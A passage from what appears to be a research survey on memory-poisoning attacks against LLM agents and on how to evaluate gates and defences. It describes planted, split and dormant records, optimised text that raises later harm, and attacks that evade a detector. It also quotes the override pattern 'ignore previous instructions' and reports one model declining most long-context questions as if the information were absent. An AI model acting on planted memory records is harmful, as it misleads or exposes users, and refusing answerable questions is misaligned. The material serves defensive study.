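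They also measured how long records stayed in the store. The number of admitted planted records fell to a fifth within three rounds, while genuine records remained.

### Following one record from storage to effect

An attack can fail at any of several stages. Yang and colleagues built 155 sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. The agent starts each session with a fresh context, and only its memory carries over. They planted one piece of text, usually in the first session, and tracked it through five memory systems. A-MEM stores linked notes, Graphiti stores a graph of relations, and Mem0 stores short extracted facts. Letta keeps a small core memory that the model always sees, plus a larger store. Memora links extracted facts to the original episodes.

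The table gives results for 93 sequences, each containing only one kind of task. The first column is the percentage of runs in which the system stored some form of the planted text. The other columns are percentages of later tasks. "Fixed" means attack text written without regard to the memory system, and "optimised" means text that another language model revised for that system.

| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved, fixed | Later effect, fixed | Later effect, optimised |
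|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9 | 89.8 | 21.0 | 44.0 |
| Graphiti | 98.4 | 33.4 | 7.8 | 9.3 |
| Letta | 98.9 | 64.9 | 15.3 | 46.3 |
| Mem0 | 60.8 | 56.7 | 7.9 | 21.0 |
| Memora | 97.9 | 86.2 | 20.4 | 29.8 |

Graphiti and Mem0 have almost the same rate of later effects under the fixed attack, but for different reasons. Mem0 often failed to store the planted text, probably because the model that extracts facts left it out. Graphiti nearly always stored the text but seldom retrieved it. In one banking run, the stored episode contained the planted text word for word, but the search returned only relations that omitted it. A developer who made Graphiti's search return whole episodes could remove that protection, even if the gate and the store stayed the same.

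The last two stages multiply:

P(later effect) = P(retrieved) × P(effect, given retrieval)

Under the fixed attack, Letta retrieved the planted text at a rate of 0.649, and the model acted on the retrieved text at a rate of 0.236, so the overall rate of harm was 0.649 × 0.236 = 0.153. Under the optimised attack, it was 0.722 × 0.641 = 0.463. Retrieval rose only slightly, so nearly all the extra harm came from the model acting more often on the text it retrieved.

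The attack's apparent severity also depends on whether one counts tasks or runs. In longer sequences that began with a large harmless history, the attack affected 5.3% of later tasks with Memora but at least one task in 45.2% of runs. The task rate is useful to an operator who wants to know how many tasks go wrong, while the run rate is useful to a user who wants to know whether any of their tasks will be affected.

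Yang and colleagues also distinguish the persistence of the original record from *propagation*, in which later writes copy the planted content into other records. With A-MEM and the fixed attack, 60% of the retrievals that contained planted content drew it from the original records alone. Under the optimised attack this fell to 37%, and copies were involved in the other 63%. Deleting the original records would then still leave copies in many of these retrievals.

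### Records that are harmless alone

*MemPoison* sorts its 1,227 cases into three levels by how the planted content is arranged. The 353 direct attacks use one record that is plainly harmful or false. The 253 split attacks spread the content over several records that are each plausible alone and mislead the model only when it reads them together. The 621 dormant attacks use a record that has no effect until a certain kind of task comes up. The planted text arrives through the user, a tool or another agent. The retriever returns three records per question.

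Ten language models answered 91–97% of the questions correctly in the clean runs. In the poisoned runs without a defence, 55–67% of their answers matched the attacker's target. The next table shows the percentage of corrupted answers at each level, averaged over the models.

| Defence | Direct | Split | Dormant | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 51.7 | 76.7 | 62.6 |
| Consistency check before storage | 4.8 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 20.1 |
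| Language model as judge before storage | 12.1 | 22.4 | 19.2 | 17.8 |
| Retrieval weighted by source reliability | 43.7 | 17.0 | 71.8 | 52.4 |
| Combination of several defences | 3.9 | 11.6 | 14.2 | 10.7 |

The consistency check removed 89% of the corruption from direct attacks, but only 56% from split attacks and 64% from dormant ones. The researchers call this gap a structural blind spot. A gate that acts before storage receives one candidate record, its source and perhaps a summary of the store. It has no access to the later question or the other records that the retriever will return with the candidate. If the harm arises only from that combination, the gate must either admit the record or refuse ordinary information that looks just like it.

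This reasoning is sound for a record that can't be distinguished from a harmless one. The table suggests that many of the planted records could be, since a gate before storage still removed more than half the corruption at every level. Weighting retrieval by source helped greatly with split attacks and hardly at all with the others, which is the reverse of what the consistency check did.

To find out which records caused the harm, the researchers removed the planted ones from the retrieved set and asked again. Between 89% and 96% of the corrupted answers became clean, depending on the level. For split attacks they also measured whether two records depend on each other:

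interaction = effect of removing record i + effect of removing record j − effect of removing both

If the attack needs both records, removing either one undoes it, and the interaction is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If either record is enough, removing just one does nothing, and the interaction is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. The measured average was 0.18, so the records depended on each other only partly.

Some of the protection against split attacks came from the retriever rather than from the gates that act before storage. Averaged over those gates, the retriever failed to return all the planted records together in 39% of split attacks. When it did return them, 84% of the attacks succeeded. The retriever returned only three records, and a split attack needs most or all of those places, so a system that retrieves eight records might fare considerably worse than these figures suggest.

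The headline success rate depends on how the researchers chose the cases. Dormant attacks make up half of the set and have the highest success rate, and weighting the levels equally would lower the undefended average from 62.6% to 57.9%. Human reviewers also checked 2,575 candidates, rejected 1,007 and marked 726 for repair, many of them split attacks whose records had failed to produce the intended effect together. About 385 of the final cases were repaired. Because the attacks were selected and improved, their success rate is suitable for comparing defences but not for estimating how often attackers succeed in practice.

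### Genuine records already in the store

Many experiments begin with an empty memory, which favours the attacker because no earlier records compete with the planted ones. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps the attacker. Their agent answers questions about hospital patients and shares one memory among all its users. The attacker, an ordinary user, tries to make questions about one patient return another patient's data.

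Starting from an empty store, the attack succeeded in 62% of trials with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers then placed six genuine records in the store beforehand, two of them about the targeted patient. Success fell to about 6% and 0%. (Some of the published percentages don't correspond to whole numbers out of the fifty planned trials, so the exact rates are uncertain.)

Doubling the number of planted queries from two to four made little difference, although it would raise the planted share of a store with six genuine records from 25% to 40%. The retriever ranked records by how few character edits separated them from the question, and genuine records about the same patient ranked above the planted ones. Retrieving more records helped the attacker. As the number retrieved rose from three to five to ten, the attack's success rate rose from 6% to 20% to 38% with GPT-4o-mini,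 and from 0% to 13% to 27% with Llama. Retrieving ten records returns all six genuine records and all four planted ones, so the ranking no longer excludes any.

It is less clear at which stage the genuine records helped. "Injection success" fell to 27% for GPT-4o-mini but stayed above 99% for Llama. Sunil and colleagues interpret the figure as the rate of retrieval for GPT-4o-mini but as the rate of acceptance into memory for Llama, so the two aren't comparable. Separate rates for each stage, like those in the MemoryDojo table, would have shown where the records helped.

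They conclude that the attack would be very hard in a real hospital system with millions of records. That may be true for patients with long histories, but when a question is about one patient, records about other people compete little with the planted ones. A newly admitted patient has no genuine records, however large the store is. The experiment didn't test six unrelated records, which would have separated the effect of a fuller store from that of relevant content.

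Gowda's results also suggest that the size of the store alone doesn't determine an attack's reach. The two attacks without a trigger lost most of their reach as the store grew, but the triggered attack still reached every targeted question at 1,000 records. The reach of one untriggered attack rose from 14% to 58% on a store whose records covered similar topics.

The same effect appears over longer histories. Yang and colleagues filled each memory with about 48 sessions of harmless conversation before the attack. The rate of later effects fell for all five systems. For Letta it fell from around 15% of later tasks to zero, but the other four still had some later effects. Evaluations need to report both figures, because the empty-store figure alone overstates the danger to an established user and the pre-filled figure alone understates it for a new user or a new topic.

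### Recovering from a false record

A planted record may get into memory despite the gate, so it is also useful to test how well later evidence corrects it. Liao and colleagues tested this in BeliefMem, their probabilistic memory, using a text-based game of household tasks. They selected 102 wrong stored conclusions that ranked high enough to be retrieved while the right conclusion was missing from the retrieved list. For each, they prepared five valid and five misleading observations, then ran ten update steps that drew on them at random, so about half of the new evidence was hostile.

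A trial counted as a correction if the right conclusion ended up ranked above the wrong one. Corrections were nearly twice as common with BeliefMem as with a memory that keeps a single conclusion per fact, and BeliefMem's took 4.75 steps on average.

The misleading observations came from the incorrect candidates for each fact. When a fact had several incorrect candidates, the false evidence could be split among them, while all the valid evidence supported one answer. The test would be harder if five false observations all supported the same wrong answer.

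BeliefMem's rule for contradictions also complicates the result. When an observation supports one candidate, the system cuts the probability of its rivals to 0.25, and a new candidate enters at 0.7 or more. Taken literally, this means the most recently supported candidate always has the highest probability, much as under last-write-wins. A single valid observation puts the right answer ahead, and the next misleading one puts it behind again. The faster correction might therefore come from a greater readiness to change rather than from the stored alternatives, as the paper claims. Starting from a correct memory and feeding it the same mixture of observations would help distinguish these explanations, because a memory that is merely quick to change would replace a right answer as quickly as a wrong one.

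### Fixed and adaptive attackers

Most of these results come from fixed attacks, written before the test. An *adaptive* attacker searches for whatever gets past the defence, as Hossain and colleagues' attacker did with its paraphrases. If A is the set of attacks open to someone with a given level of access, and s(a) is the success rate of attack a against the defence, then

max s(a) over A ≥ s(a₀)

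for any fixed attack a₀ in A. Apart from sampling and scoring errors, a fixed set therefore gives a lower bound on what an adaptive attacker with the same access could achieve. It isn't a bound for an attacker with less access, such as one who can't place a trigger in the user's question. When the fixed attacks all fail, the bound is zero, which is compatible with any true value.

The last two columns of the MemoryDojo table show how loose the bound can be. To produce the optimised text, Yang and colleagues gave a language model a description of each memory system and feedback from trial runs in a separate environment. Optimising the text increased later effects for every system, by between 1.6 and 31 percentage points. Letta ranked in the middle under the fixed attack but worst under the optimised one, so someone choosing a memory system on the fixed results could have picked badly. For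 three of the five systems, the optimised text was less effective than the fixed text in the session where it arrived. With Graphiti, the immediate success rate fell from 23% to 4% while later effects increased, so a test that ended with the first session would have recorded a weaker attack.

A detector with a mathematical guarantee still needs this kind of test. Gowda's detector flags a new record if it is unusually similar to recent questions, because a planted record has to resemble a question to be retrieved. The paper proves that, for one version of the similarity score, any small continuous change to a record's vector that makes it less suspicious also lowers its retrieval rank. The proof doesn't cover changes to text, which are discrete. When an attacker who knew the detector's settings made small text changes that preserved a record's meaning and rank, 80–100% of the altered records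 escaped detection.

Adaptation explains only part of that figure. Before the attacker adapted, the detector in its ordinary setting had caught none of the records from one attack, 40% from another and 20% from the third. For the third, adaptation reduced the rate from 20% to zero. Evaluations should compare the same defence before and after adaptation, and state the attacker's knowledge and number of attempts, because an attacker allowed a thousand attempts will usually find more successful attacks than one allowed ten. Even the best attack from such a search only raises the lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

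### The advantage of never updating

Tests with fixed facts favor a memory that never updates. In the worked example with h set to zero and ε at 0.1, a memory that stopped updating after its first honest observation would score 100%, compared with 99.1% for the three-of-five gate.

Clean accuracy detects only some of these over-strict systems. In *MemPoison*, a filter that rejects text that a language model rates as improbable lowered clean accuracy from 94% to 61%, because it kept harmless background records out of the store. But a system that stores the background records and then never revises them loses no accuracy in the clean runs, so the benchmark needed its separate control with legitimate updates.

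Sunil and colleagues accidentally produced the extreme case when they used GPT-4o-mini to judge trustworthiness. Their gate rejected all 23 records that reached it, so no planted record got in and the memory stayed empty. With Gemini-2.0-Flash as the judge, the gate accepted 82 of 151 records at the highest possible trust score, and 54 of those were planted.

Their experiment kept the facts fixed, so it did not test whether an agent would accept a genuine change. The planted text was a false claim that one patient's data had moved to another patient's number. Hospitals do sometimes merge duplicate records, and a genuine notice of a merger would read much the same. An agent that ignored every such notice would always be right in the experiment, but the six genuine records that protected it from the false claim would also keep it using the old number after a real merger.

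## Ungated baselines and other controls

A gate may block every attack by refusing everything, as the hospital agent's gate did with GPT-4o-mini as its judge. A gated memory may also answer well because of a good retriever or a clearer prompt rather than its gate. To find out what the gate contributes, an experimenter compares the system with others that each differ from it in one known way, starting with the ungated baseline.

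### Removing the gate and nothing else

For the same questions, asked after the same stream,

effect of the gate = score with the gate − score without it

The difference between the gated system and the ungated baseline measures the gate's effect only if both use the same models to manage the memory and answer questions, the same starting store, retriever and prompt, the same limits on storage and model calls, and the same observations in the same order. One way to build the baseline is to leave the gate running but ignore its decisions, so that every observation follows the same path and the log shows what the gate would have refused. If the gate calls a model five times for each record, the experimenter should either let the baseline make as many extra calls elsewhere or report the gate's additional calls.

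Bhowmik's study of memory defences, *The Price of Safety*, shows how a comparison can mislead when the two systems use different models. An earlier version reported that filtering retrieved memories lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, but the filtered system used gpt-4o-mini and the unfiltered baseline used a Gemini model. Bhowmik then ran gpt-4o-mini without the filter and found that the change of model alone accounted for 2.9 of the 4.4 points. With the same model in both systems, the filter changed accuracy by +0.6 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

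Even well-matched runs will diverge, because refusing an observation changes what the memory manager extracts later. In one of Bhowmik's conversations, blocking a single turn left only 31% of the answers word for word the same as the baseline's. Results also vary through ordinary noise. In one conversation, two defences that never blocked anything appeared to raise accuracy by 6.1 and 9.1 points, which is two and three questions out of 33. A gate that never fires is therefore a useful control, since any difference between its results and the baseline's is noise.

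The retriever can affect accuracy as much as the memory system under test. In *MemDelta*, Wang (2026) changed one component at a time on LongMemEval-S, a set of 500 questions about long synthetic conversation histories. The simplest system cuts each history into passages and returns the ten most similar to the question. It measures similarity with an *embedding model*, which turns text into a list of numbers. Replacing a small embedding model, MiniLM, with a larger one from OpenAI raised accuracy from 47.2% to 53.4%.

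That swap reversed the ranking of plain retrieval and Mem0, the memory system that stores short extracted facts. On 88 questions, Mem0 scored 72.7%, plain retrieval with MiniLM 61.4%, and plain retrieval with the OpenAI model 73.9%. Mem0 also needed more than 1,000 model calls and about two hours to process each history, whereas plain retrieval took about a minute and made no language-model calls. The result doesn't show that Mem0 and plain retrieval with the OpenAI model are equally good, because the 90% interval for the difference runs from about 11 points in favour of plain retrieval to 8 in favour of Mem0, and the 88 questions included none from the benchmark's category of updated facts. On the 78 questions in that category, plain retrieval scored 62.8% with either embedding model.

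Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Presentation, Not Mechanism*, found the same kind of problem in the layout of the prompt. Their memory, RevisionLedger, records which values of a fact have been replaced and how each statement relates to the others. They tested it on questions where a value changes and later returns, such as a timeout that goes from 30 seconds to 60 and back to 30. RevisionLedger scored 0.182 higher in accuracy than a baseline that listed the same facts without marking any as replaced.

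But RevisionLedger also showed the facts in a clearer, time-ordered layout, so Jiang and colleagues built a control with the same layout and the marking switched off. The control scored 0.159 higher than the baseline. Turning the marking back on added 0.025 (95% interval −0.005 to 0.057), or 0.021 when a second model judged the answers. Human checking suggested that about half of the questions labelled as reversals weren't true reversals, but on 25 confirmed ones the gain from marking was again indistinguishable from zero. A simpler memory that only marks records as live or ended did better, scoring 0.087 above the control.

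The layout can also put the more elaborate memory at a disadvantage. On questions about a fact's previous value, RevisionLedger scored about 0.72 and the simpler memory 0.60 when the model received only the stored records. When the prompt also included the original text, RevisionLedger fell to 0.31, the simpler memory scored 0.55, and the baseline with no marking scored highest, at 0.61.

None of these tests had an attacker, but the same control applies to gates. If a gated system labels its records "verified" or sorts them by trust, the ungated baseline should show its records in the same format. Otherwise the experimenter can't tell whether an improvement came from better records in the store or from how they were presented to the model.

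### What the other controls rule out

The ungated baseline shows whether the gate is better than accepting everything. Each control in the next table tests another explanation for a good score.

| Control | What it does | If the gated system scores no higher |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | Answers from the question alone | The questions don't need memory, or the memory does harm |
| Frozen memory | Keeps the starting store and writes nothing | Writing during use has added nothing |
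| Last-write-wins | Replaces the old value with the newest | The newest statement in this stream is usually true |
| Random gate | Accepts the same share of observations, chosen blindly | Any gain over the ungated baseline may come from having a smaller store |
| Oracle gate | Accepts observations by their true labels | This is expected, and the gap shows how much a better gate could gain |
| Full history | Puts the whole stream in the model's context | The memory may save money, but it doesn't improve answers |

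### No memory

On LongMemEval-S, GPT-4o-mini answered 2.2% of the questions correctly without memory and 3.2% with random passages from the history. The model therefore needs relevant passages to answer most of the questions. Without these two controls, readers couldn't tell how much of a 47% score might come from guessing.

*MemTrapBench* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses questions of the opposite kind, which a model can answer without any history. Each of its 1,050 cases begins with a conversation that establishes a habit, rule or belief, and ends with a related question to which that habit, rule or belief doesn't apply. In one, the conversation contains number puzzles solved with ordinary arithmetic, but the last puzzle, making 24 from 4, 1, 1 and 1, needs a factorial (4! = 24). In another, the user requires a strict XML template for production work, then asks for one plain number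 as a quick local check. A judging model scored the answers for correctness, format, relevance and efficiency.

| Memory | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.2 | 81.8 |
| Full history in context | 60.7 | 71.0 |
| Best of four memory systems | 71.2 | 70.1 |
| Worst of four memory systems | 54.7 | 62.9 |

Every form of memory lowered the average score on both models by at least ten points. A further control supports the explanation that the content of the history caused the drop. On a subset where the task changes partway through, the score was 92.3 without memory, 94.4 with a similar history that contained no trap, and 31.1 with the trap. Using a quarter of the history raised that last score only to 36.0.

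The result shows that memory can do harm even when its records are accurate. The earlier puzzles were solved correctly, so a gate that checks whether records are true would have admitted them. The result doesn't show that memory is harmful in general, because the researchers selected questions on which memory could offer little help, and they call the benchmark a diagnostic stress test. An evaluation therefore needs some questions that depend on memory and some that don't, with a no-memory score for each kind.

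### Frozen memory and last-write-wins

A gate can beat the ungated baseline and still do worse than not writing to memory at all. This happened with the language-model gate that Xiong and colleagues tested on a driving agent. Without the frozen control, in which the agent writes nothing new to memory, the gate would have looked like a success. This control was hard to beat because the agent's starting examples were correct answers taken from training data.

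Other work suggests that updating a memory can make it worse even without an attack. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports that agents that kept rewriting their notes could become less capable as they gained experience. In the clearest case, an agent got worse at the same problems it had made its notes from. The study attributes this to small errors of generalisation that build up over repeated rewrites.

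The frozen control is hard to beat when the facts are fixed but nearly useless when they change often, so experimenters who vary h should rerun the control at each value.

Last-write-wins has the opposite bias. If it matches the gated system, the stream probably contains too few lies to test a gate. An ungated system can accept everything either by overwriting the old value, as last-write-wins does, or by keeping the new value beside it. Murshed found that keeping both could make a model lose most of its accuracy when the prompt showed no dates. A paper that reports an "ungated" score should therefore state which method it used.

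### A random gate with the same acceptance rate

A gate makes the store smaller, and a smaller store can be easier to search even if the gate chose badly. To test for this, *ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) compares its gate with a random one that accepts each record with a probability of 0.6. On a synthetic test where half of the candidate records were false, the word overlap between the answers and the correct ones was 0.474 with no gate, 0.443 with the random gate and 0.840 with the paper's gate. Discarding records at random didn't help, so the gain came from which records the paper's gate discarded.

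The acceptance rates did not match, however. The published precision and recall imply that their gate accepted about 51% of the candidates on the synthetic test. In a test based on long conversations, it accepted 44% and the random gate accepted 86%, which may be so high because one turn can yield several records, each with its own chance of acceptance. A more exact method is to shuffle the gate's own decisions among the observations, so that both gates accept the same number. Shuffling separately within each channel, such as user turns and web pages, also shows whether the gate does more than accept some channels more often than others.

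### An oracle gate

With the oracle's score, an experimenter can express a gate's gain as a share of the possible gain:

share of the gap closed = (gate − ungated) / (oracle − ungated)

In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, the language-model gate closed 71% of the gap for the medical-records agent, 25% for the driving agent and 20% for the agent that classified network attacks. The last figure is less informative because that agent's gap was only 3.3 points.

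Oracle baselines differ in the information they are given. In *Learning Personalized Memory Gating from Delayed One-Sided Feedback* (2026), the oracle stores only the facts that later sessions require, while the opposite baseline stores every extracted fact. *Write What Matters* (2026), which studies memory inside a model's own network, uses an oracle that is told which parts of the input are facts and which are filler, but not which fact the question will be about. An oracle told only which statements are true would store all the true ones, however trivial. In a small store, a gate that predicts future questions well could beat that oracle, so an oracle's score isn't always an upper limit.

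The oracle also has to differ from the other systems only in its decisions. In *Write What Matters*, the oracle never wrote the question into memory, while a system that wrote everything did, so part of the gap between them could come from how they handled questions.

Some gates receive nearly the same information as the oracle. In *Selective Memory for Artificial Intelligence*, Zahn and Chana stored 10 correct facts from high-reputation sources among 40 false or outdated ones from low-reputation sources. The ungated system answered 13.3% of the questions correctly and the gated system 100%. Their gate relied mainly on reputation, which they had assigned to match correctness. They acknowledge that their earlier simulations had effectively given the gate the true labels. The comparison shows how much damage an unfiltered store can do, but a harder test would include some false facts from reputable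 sources.

### The full history in context

Putting the entire history in the prompt removes the memory system, so any remaining errors can't have come from storage or retrieval. In Wang's comparison, this control set an upper limit for only some models, though many people would expect it to do so for all of them.

| Answering model | Questions | Plain retrieval (%) | Full history (%) | Difference (points) |
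|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 500 | 47.2 | 49.8 | +2.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 56.0 | 70.0 | +14.0 |
| Claude Sonnet | 300 | 44.7 | 14.0 | −30.7 |

The difference for GPT-4o-mini could be due to chance. Claude Sonnet did so badly with the full history of about 115,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read) because it declined to answer 63% of the questions, often responding that the information wasn't there. Cutting the history to about 47,000 tokens raised its score to 38%, still well below the 61% it got with retrieval on the same 100 questions. A study that tested only one of these models would have reached a confident conclusion about retrieval that depended on which model it used.

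The three models answered different numbers of questions from the top of a list sorted by type, so the mix of question types also differed. This difference doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. Gemini was given the first 100 questions, and on 88 of those, GPT-4o-mini scored 60.2% with the full history and 61.4% with retrieval.

The uneven sets do distort another of Wang's comparisons, in which a model kept its own page of notes. Wang compares the notes' score of 42% on the first 100 questions with retrieval's 47.2% on all 500, a gap of 5.2 points. On the 70 questions that both systems answered about facts the user had mentioned in a single session, the notes scored 58.6% and retrieval 75.7%, a gap of 17.1 points.

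When the stream contains planted text, the full history contains it too. A gated memory can then beat the full-history control by keeping the planted text away from the model, even if it also loses some true facts.

### Precision, recall and contamination

These controls all compare final answers. It is also possible to score the gate's decisions directly, and Zhang and Li define three measures for this:

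contamination rate = false records accepted / all records accepted

precision = true records accepted / all records accepted = 1 − contamination rate

recall = true records accepted / all true candidates

The false-rejection rate is one minus recall. Their gate prompts a language model five times to rate, from 0 to 1, how well the source text supports a candidate record, and accepts the record if the average rating is at least 0.7. The results below are for Qwen2.5-32B, the main model they tested, with half the candidates false.

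| Test | Contamination without the gate (%) | Contamination with the gate (%) | Recall with the gate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic documents | 50.0 | 1.2 | 100 |
| Long conversations | 50.0 | 34.1 | 58 |
| Shorter conversations about personal details | 50.0 | 36.7 | 93 |

Zhang and Li treat the first row as an upper bound because the documents were short and unambiguous and the main verifier had also generated them. In the long conversations, the gate accepted 29 of 50 true records and 15 of 50 false ones. It did worst on facts that speakers had implied or spread over many turns, because it looks for explicit support.

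A record counts as true here if it matches its source. This definition is sensible for the problem the paper addresses, where a language model misreads a text and stores something the text never stated. It doesn't protect against false texts. If a web page falsely states "The user has relocated to Daegu" and the memory manager copies the sentence faithfully, the record matches its source, so the gate should accept it and the measures will count the decision as correct. Zhang and Li warn that consistency is only a proxy for correctness and that the source may be unreliable.

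In their conversation tests, the gate instead checks whether the existing memory supports each candidate. The experimenters had already stored the true facts there, and each false candidate differed from a true one in one detail. Because the facts never changed during the test, a gate could do well by rejecting anything that contradicts the memory, but it would then also reject a true report that someone had moved.

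Contamination and precision also depend on the fraction of candidates that are false. Suppose the gate accepts 30% of false records and 58% of true ones, as it did in the long conversations, but only 1% of the candidates are false. Contamination then falls from 1% without the gate to about 0.5% with it, while the gate still rejects 42% of the true records. These acceptance rates stay the same in a stream with a different ε, provided the attacks and the true observations are of the same kind. Precision changes with ε, so papers should report it along with both acceptance rates.

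### When attacks are rare

The effect is stronger still for the records a gate refuses. Take a gate that blocks 90% of attacks and wrongly refuses 5% of true observations. The share of its rejections that are right is

0.9ε / (0.9ε + 0.05(1 − ε))

The table applies this to 10,000 observations at two adversarial shares.

| | ε = 15% | ε = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that arrive | 1,500 | 10 |
| Attacks the gate blocks | 1,350 | 9 |
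| True observations it refuses | 425 | 500 |
| Share of rejections that are right | 76% | 1.8% |
| Share of accepted observations that are attacks | 1.8% | 0.01% |

The gate is the same in both columns. When ε is 15%, about three in four of the observations it rejects are attacks. When ε is 0.1%, it rejects about 55 true observations for every attack it rejects, and someone reviewing the rejections might soon stop looking. Most rejections are correct only when ε is above about 5.3%.

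The gate may still be useful at 0.1%. If a planted instruction could make the model send a user's private mail to a stranger, blocking it may matter more than remembering 55 ordinary facts. The operator has to make that judgement, because an accuracy score that counts every error equally ignores how much harm each error does.

When attacks are a small share of observations, reducing false rejections also raises the share of the gate's rejections that are correct far more than catching the last few attacks does. At ε = 0.1%, blocking every attack would raise that share only from 1.8% to 2.0%. Halving the false-rejection rate to 2.5% would raise it to 3.5%.

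### Cost on conversations without attacks

*The Price of Safety* tests four defences, separately and all together, on conversations with nothing to block. Bhowmik took the first 150 turns of five long conversations from LoCoMo, asked 255 questions about them, and ran every condition three times.

| Defence | How it works | What it blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Sanitisation | Searches each turn for eight patterns, such as "ignore previous instructions" | Nothing |
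| Provenance check | Blocks turns that didn't come from the user | Nothing |
| Anomaly detection | A language model labels each turn suspicious or benign before storage | 9 of 2,250 turns |
| Filter on retrieval | A language model decides whether to trust each retrieved memory | 2.2% of the memories it judged |

None of the defences detectably reduced accuracy, but the 95% intervals ranged from ±2.4 to ±4.6 points, so a real drop of one or two points could easily have gone unnoticed. Accuracy rose by 4.7 points with anomaly detection, but Bhowmik doesn't count this as a benefit, because the blocked turns had changed the later store and the difference was not significant in some of the other tests. The nine blocked turns were the same three turns in each of the three runs, so the evidence about false alarms comes from 750 distinct turns.

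Accuracy was also a less sensitive measure than a count of what the defences withheld. The retrieval filter removed at least one memory from 14.9% of the questions. In a blind audit of 50 removals, 48 were not justified by the memory's content, and 26 of those 48 took away something relevant to the question. Only three of the 26 turned a right answer into a wrong one. The same filter might do visible harm with other questions, or with fewer memories that could supply the answer. Bhowmik cites an example from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that read hostile text, where false alarms from one detector cut GPT-4o's success on attack-free tasks from 69.0% to 41.5%.

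This test measures how often a defence refuses true observations, so a low refusal rate is no evidence that it stops attacks. A gate that accepts everything would get a perfect score while offering no protection. The provenance check was in effect such a gate. It accepted every turn regardless of the text, because LoCoMo doesn't record where a turn came from and the software treated every turn as the user's. Sanitisation could have fired but didn't, which is what one would expect from either a precise filter or one that misses most attacks.

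The false-alarm rate is still useful. If anomaly detection refused 0.4% of true observations and blocked 90% of attacks, 18% of the observations it rejected would be attacks at ε = 0.1%, compared with 1.8% for the gate in the example above. The 90% is an assumption, since Bhowmik tested no attacks. The 0.4% comes from friendly conversations in which people seldom contradict what they said earlier, so it may be too low for the observations that matter most when facts change, such as a user's report of a new address.

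## Experiments that mix true changes and attacks in one stream

Zhao and colleagues test the same memory manager on ordinary facts, changed facts and attacks, and count it as an improvement only if it does no worse on any of the three. They designed the evaluation this way because a manager can pass a test on changing facts alone by accepting every observation, and can pass a test on planted text alone by never altering a record.

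### Three categories of input

An input is *outdated* if the speaker reports a change to something on record about them, either explicitly ("I moved to Seoul") or by implication, as when someone mentions that their running club has disbanded. An input is *poisoning* if it contains an attack, which is either a false statement about something needed to answer a later question or an instruction for how the agent should act on later requests. All other inputs are *standard*. The manager never receives these labels.

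As in the Seoul and Daegu example, the manager should handle a change by adding the new value and amending the old record, and handle an attack by keeping the planted sentence out. From a standard input, it should store whatever later inputs may need. A bad write usually causes problems later, so the researchers score later questions and assign each one to the category of the change or attack it depends on.

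### Scoring the answer and the records behind it

A correct answer does not prove that the memory was in order, because the answering model may have guessed or may have known the fact from training. Evidence-conditioned accuracy (ECA) therefore multiplies two checks:

ECA = 1[the answer is correct] × 1[C ⊆ S]

Each bracket equals one if its condition holds and zero otherwise. S is the set of records that the manager selects for the answering model. C, the *correct memory*, is the set of stored records that the question needs. It exists only if none of those records is outdated or poisoned and together they contain all the necessary information. If the store contains no such set, the score is zero whatever the manager selects. The ECA for a category is the average score over its questions.

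If a user moved from Busan to Seoul in June and asks in September, "Which cities have I lived in this year?", the model needs both the Busan and Seoul records to answer.

| Store | Selected | Answer | ECA |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Until June, lived in Busan" and "Lives in Seoul" | Both | Busan and Seoul | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| The same | Only the Seoul record | Busan and Seoul | 1 × 0 = 0 |
| The same | Both | Seoul | 0 × 1 = 0 |
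| "Lives in Busan" and "Lives in Seoul" | Both | Busan and Seoul | 1 × 0 = 0 |

In the last row, the user got the right answer, but the manager never amended the old record, so no correct memory exists. The same store could easily lead the model to suggest a dentist in Busan on the next question, even if a failing mark seems harsh on this one.

Taken literally, the formula checks only that the selection includes the right records, so a selection with the Busan and Seoul records plus the planted Daegu record could still count as correct. This does not seem to have happened in the published results, where ECA on attacked questions and the attack success rate never add up to more than 100% in more than two dozen trained versions of the manager. Still, anyone who adopts ECA should report the attack success rate beside it.

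Zhao and colleagues define one manager as more robust than another if its ECA is at least as high in every category and higher in at least one. Under this rule, a thirty-point gain on attacks cannot make up for a one-point loss on ordinary facts, and two managers are not ranked if each has the higher ECA in some category. The definition has no margin for noise, so a very small difference can determine whether one manager counts as more robust.

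### What the managers scored

Each row in the test is one scored question. The test has 866 standard rows from three long LoCoMo conversations, 597 outdated rows based on STALE, and 47 attacked rows based on PoisonedRAG, a collection of general-knowledge questions with false search passages written to mislead. The three categories count equally in the overall average, so one attacked row weighs as much as about 18 standard ones. The attack scores are also imprecise because they come from only 47 rows.

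All the managers in the main comparison use Qwen3-4B, a small open model. For each manager, the same larger model answers the questions from at most eight records. The starting point is untuned Qwen3-4B with the same prompts. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 21,656 synthetic examples. These include many versions of one 41-turn conversation with changes and attacks inserted, as well as separate sets of search passages. The researchers discarded inserted turns if a simple cue, such as length, recency or shared words, could predict the correct way to handle them.

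| Manager | Standard: ECA | Outdated: accuracy | Outdated: ECA | Attacked: ECA | Attack selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 40.6 | 31.5 | 9.0 | 5.0 | 92.2 |
| Mem0 | 42.4 | 48.6 | 7.0 | 2.1 | 70.2 |
| A-Mem | 50.3 | 49.1 | 11.2 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Fine-tuned | 57.3 | 43.2 | 28.5 | 34.0 | 59.6 |

The fine-tuned manager had the highest ECA in every category, but it selected a planted record in 59.6% of the attacked cases. The average over three training runs was 50.4%, so the run in the table was worse than average. A-MemGuard, a published defence that stores everything and drops retrieved records that look inconsistent with the rest, raised ECA on attacked rows from 5.0 to 21.3. But it lowered standard ECA from 40.6 to 33.3, because some of the records it dropped were valid.

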